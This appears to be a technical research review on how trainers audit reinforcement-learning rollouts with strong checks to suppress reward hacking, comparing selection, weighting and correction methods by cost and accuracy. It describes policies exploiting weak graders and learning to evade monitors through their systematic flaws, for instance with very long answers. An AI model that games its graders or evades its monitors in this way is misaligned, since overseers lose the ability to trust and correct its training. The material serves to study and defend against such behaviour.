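In LeetCode, low-pass selection still worked with a budget of a fifth of the accepted rollouts, leaving exploits at 0.12% and 0.27% in two runs. It failed with a budget of a tenth, leaving them at 40% and 45%. The smaller budget saved few checks. One of the failed runs used 801, while the runs at a fifth used roughly 850, about 60% of the number used at a third. When an audit fails, the policy's pass rate stays high, so the trainer keeps paying for checks.

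Li and colleagues made the tenth work by multiplying the audits' effect on the advantages by 3.1, after GRPO had divided by the standard deviation. This was a single run, which ended with 0.04% exploits after 456 checks. The team took the factor from recorded rollouts it had already labeled, so a trainer with a new task could not simply copy it.

Removing an exploit also takes more audits if auditing starts late. In a LeetCode trial that began from step 120 of the unaudited run instead of step 80, auditing a fifth of the accepted rollouts by low-pass selection left exploits at 31%. This is probably because the exploit had spread into groups where most rollouts pass, which this method audits last. Exploits spread this way in the runs that used the failure reward, where the share found in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. Groups with few passes then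 held no more exploits than randomly chosen groups.

Choosing groups better could reduce the number of checks further. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues used the strong labels to pick the groups in which a correction would change the advantages most. This matched low-pass selection with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups in which an audit would change nothing. A trainer cannot use the method directly, since it needs the labels in advance, but the result suggests that a way to recognize such groups without checking them could halve the number of checks.

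Li and colleagues could often tell before training whether a budget would be enough. They took the starting policy's rollouts on about 1,000 prompts, added up the advantages that exploits would receive under a given audit method, and predicted that exploits would die out if the total was negative. These predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 recorded before the run. The size of the total was a poorer guide, because one method made it more negative than low-pass selection did but trained a worse policy.

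The forecast needs a strong label for every accepted rollout. One set of 1,000 Countdown-Code groups contained 5,250 accepted rollouts, so labeling them took more strong checks than the 5,089 needed to audit the whole 40-step run. Forecasting is worthwhile only if the run is much longer than 40 steps or the strong check is cheap.

Trainers can also use strong checks before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned several models on 15,599 example solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, all of which had passed the weak check. About 1.2% of the solutions were exploits, which was enough to make models that had not exploited the test on their own learn to do so during reinforcement learning. One model's exploit rate ended above 96%. When the team used the strong check to remove the exploits from the examples, the exploit rate stayed near zero and the policy solved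 about 78% of the problems, the best result of any method they tried. At the medical run's price of 23 cents per check, screening the examples would cost about $3,600, which the trainer would pay only once, however many runs followed.

### Making each audit count for more

Low-pass selection deliberately leaves some exploits unchecked, so its update differs from the one a full audit would produce. Inverse-probability weighting, an old technique from survey statistics, avoids this bias. The trainer audits each accepted rollout with probability p, and a caught exploit stands in for those that nobody checked. If a full audit would give it the reward c, it gets

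a + (c − a) / p

In Countdown-Code, a caught exploit should earn 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28, or −5.94. The average reward for an exploit is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, the same as under a full audit. If GRPO uses centered advantages, the average update is also the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this, because the huge penalty inflates the deviation it is divided by. However low a reward goes, the advantage of a rollout in a group of K can never fall below

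−(K − 1) / √K

This is −2.47 in a group of eight and −3.75 in a group of 16. Suppose a Countdown-Code group has four exploits and four honest failures, and the audit catches one exploit. The caught exploit gets an advantage of −2.42, but each of the three uncaught exploits gets +0.59, more than the +0.17 for each failure. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, the exploits' total advantage divided by the group size is +0.016. It would be −0.468 with a full audit and +0.468 with no audit, so the weighting nearly cancels the push toward exploits. In training with inverse-probability weighting, the exploit rate ended at 19.1% with the division and 0.8% without it.

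The cap also limits what a trainer can achieve by checking rarely and penalizing exploits heavily. Low-pass selection that checked a tenth of the accepted rollouts, with a penalty of −11.5, suppressed LeetCode exploits for about 15 steps, but they then rose again and reached 45% when the team continued the run. Random single checks with the same penalty did better when they covered 40% of accepted rollouts, removing the exploits in one of two runs and leaving 13.7% in the other.

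According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues' correction works around the cap by adjusting the advantages after the division. The trainer audits each group with probability q. For an audited group, it computes advantages from both the weak and the audited rewards, divides the difference (audited minus weak) by q, and adds the result to the weak-reward advantages. With q = 1/3, each exploit in the group with four exploits and twelve failures gets +1.68 if the group isn't audited and 1.68 − 3.35 × 3, or about −8.4, if it is. The average is −1.68, exactly what a full audit would give, though no single update uses that value.

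That noise appears to matter. All the methods in the table brought Countdown-Code exploits to about 2% or less. The last column shows the trained policies' accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems.

| Method | Strong checks | Accuracy compared with low-pass selection |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass selection | 1,393–1,403 | (baseline) |
| Full audit with the reflected penalty | 4,931–5,089 | 2.1 points higher to 2.2 lower |
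| Inverse-probability weighting, no division | 1,225–1,355 | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Sakib and colleagues' correction, equal q for all groups | about 1,430 | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| The same correction, higher q for groups with few passes | 1,498, plus 5,250 to set q | 1.2 points lower |

The full audit has the same average update as Sakib and colleagues' correction but matched low-pass selection, so the correction's loss must come from the randomness of its estimate. Raising q for groups with few passes recovered most of the loss. Li and colleagues did not identify which part of the randomness causes it. The ranges cover three runs each, but the row with varying q covers only one. The advantage over inverse-probability weighting is barely significant across three runs (p = 0.04). In LeetCode, the correction did about as well as low-pass selection, but accuracy there hardly changes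 even when exploits are widespread, so that comparison would probably have missed a loss.

Li and colleagues also tried the projected correction that Moya and colleagues tested on a toy task. The original version destroyed the policy in one step. With an adapted version, exploits rose to 64.8% of rollouts.

### When the strong check is an expensive judge

Li and colleagues tested policies with 3 and 4 billion parameters, in 40-step windows that began after the exploit had emerged. Their strong checks were cheap, reliable programs. They say they have not tested a strong check that is expensive or makes mistakes, which is what a trainer who pays for a judge usually has.

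The method would still save money. If the weak grader accepts half of the medical run's 30,720 rollouts, auditing a third of them costs about $1,200 and a fifth about $700, compared with $3,500 for all of them. It would add some time to each step, because the trainer can sort the groups only after the weak grader has scored the whole step, so the strong judge cannot start while the policy is still generating rollouts. If judging time is proportional to the number of rollouts, auditing 43 of 128 accepted rollouts adds about four minutes to each step, compared with 24 minutes for grading all 256.

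The judge's mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose it audits the LeetCode group with four exploits and twelve failures and misses one exploit. The three it catches get an advantage of −1.75, and the missed one gets +2.25, more than the +1.68 it would have had with no audit. This happens because the penalty lowers the group's average, which puts the missed exploit's reward further above it. If the judge misses exploits at random, this does little harm, because the caught ones outweigh the missed one. If it always misses the same kind, training moves the policy toward that kind faster than it would with no audit.

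Wrong rejections do the most harm on hard prompts, which is where low-pass selection concentrates its checks. One correct answer alongside 15 failures gets an advantage of +3.75. If the judge wrongly rejects it, the penalty changes this to −3.75, the strongest discouragement GRPO can give, whereas the failure reward would only reduce it to zero. If the judge rejects a share f of correct answers, the average advantage of a lone correct answer under the penalty is 3.75 × (1 − 2f). Rejecting 10% of correct answers therefore removes a fifth of the signal, and rejecting half removes all of it.

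*Steering RL Training* gives some evidence on fallible checks. Wong had a monitor check all rollouts for exploits and cut the reward of flagged rollouts by 3, so that a caught exploit earned 0.5, the same as a failure. A perfect monitor kept exploits at about 0%. A monitor with simulated random errors, right 90% of the time, let exploits reach 15% on average, because they became common in one run. Since this monitor missed 10% of exploits, an exploit earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Wong suggests a penalty of 4, which would lower the average to −0.1. The reflected penalty would lower it to −1.9.

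Heavier penalties also fall on honest rollouts that the monitor flags by mistake. Wong also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, without reasoning and with one verdict per rollout. It classified 67% of rollouts correctly in a test before training, but only about 50% during training. It still flagged 85% to 95% of the exploits, so it must also have flagged many honest answers. Penalizing the flagged rollouts gave some protection against exploits, but the policy learned noticeably less about programming. Removing them from the update instead failed in two of three runs. The judge's fees were $884 of the project's $7,909 total, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, a page on Manifund, a site that funds research projects.

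The kind of errors a monitor made mattered as well as the number. A probe on the policy's internal state was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it kept exploits at 0%, a lower rate than with the simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. Wong suspects that the probe also reacts to early signs of an exploit.

A policy can also learn to evade the judge. In one run where exploits broke out, the answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was wrong far more often than right. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that policies learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. It also reports that monitors that gave the policy more information suppressed exploits better, but policies evaded them more often. Adding easier problems can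 reduce exploits, according to the same paper. This is consistent with how advantages are calculated within a group, since an exploit has a lower advantage when other answers in its group are correct.

Rubric rewards need a further change because a score such as 0.7 is neither a pass nor a failure. A trainer could set a threshold for counting passes and replace the penalty with 2s − w, where w is the weak grader's score and s is the strong judge's. An answer that the weak grader scores at 0.9 and the strong judge at 0.6 would then earn 0.3. This formula extends the reflected penalty to graded scores, but Li and colleagues did not test it, and it doubles any error in the strong judge's score.

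Under low-pass selection, a second judge, preferably from another company, can be asked to confirm each rejection in the groups where a wrong rejection does the most damage. This adds few checks because those groups have only one or two accepted rollouts. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and their errors are independent, both will reject the same correct answer only once in 400 cases. Judges often fail on the same rollouts, so the real rate will be higher. Requiring two rejections also lets more exploits through.
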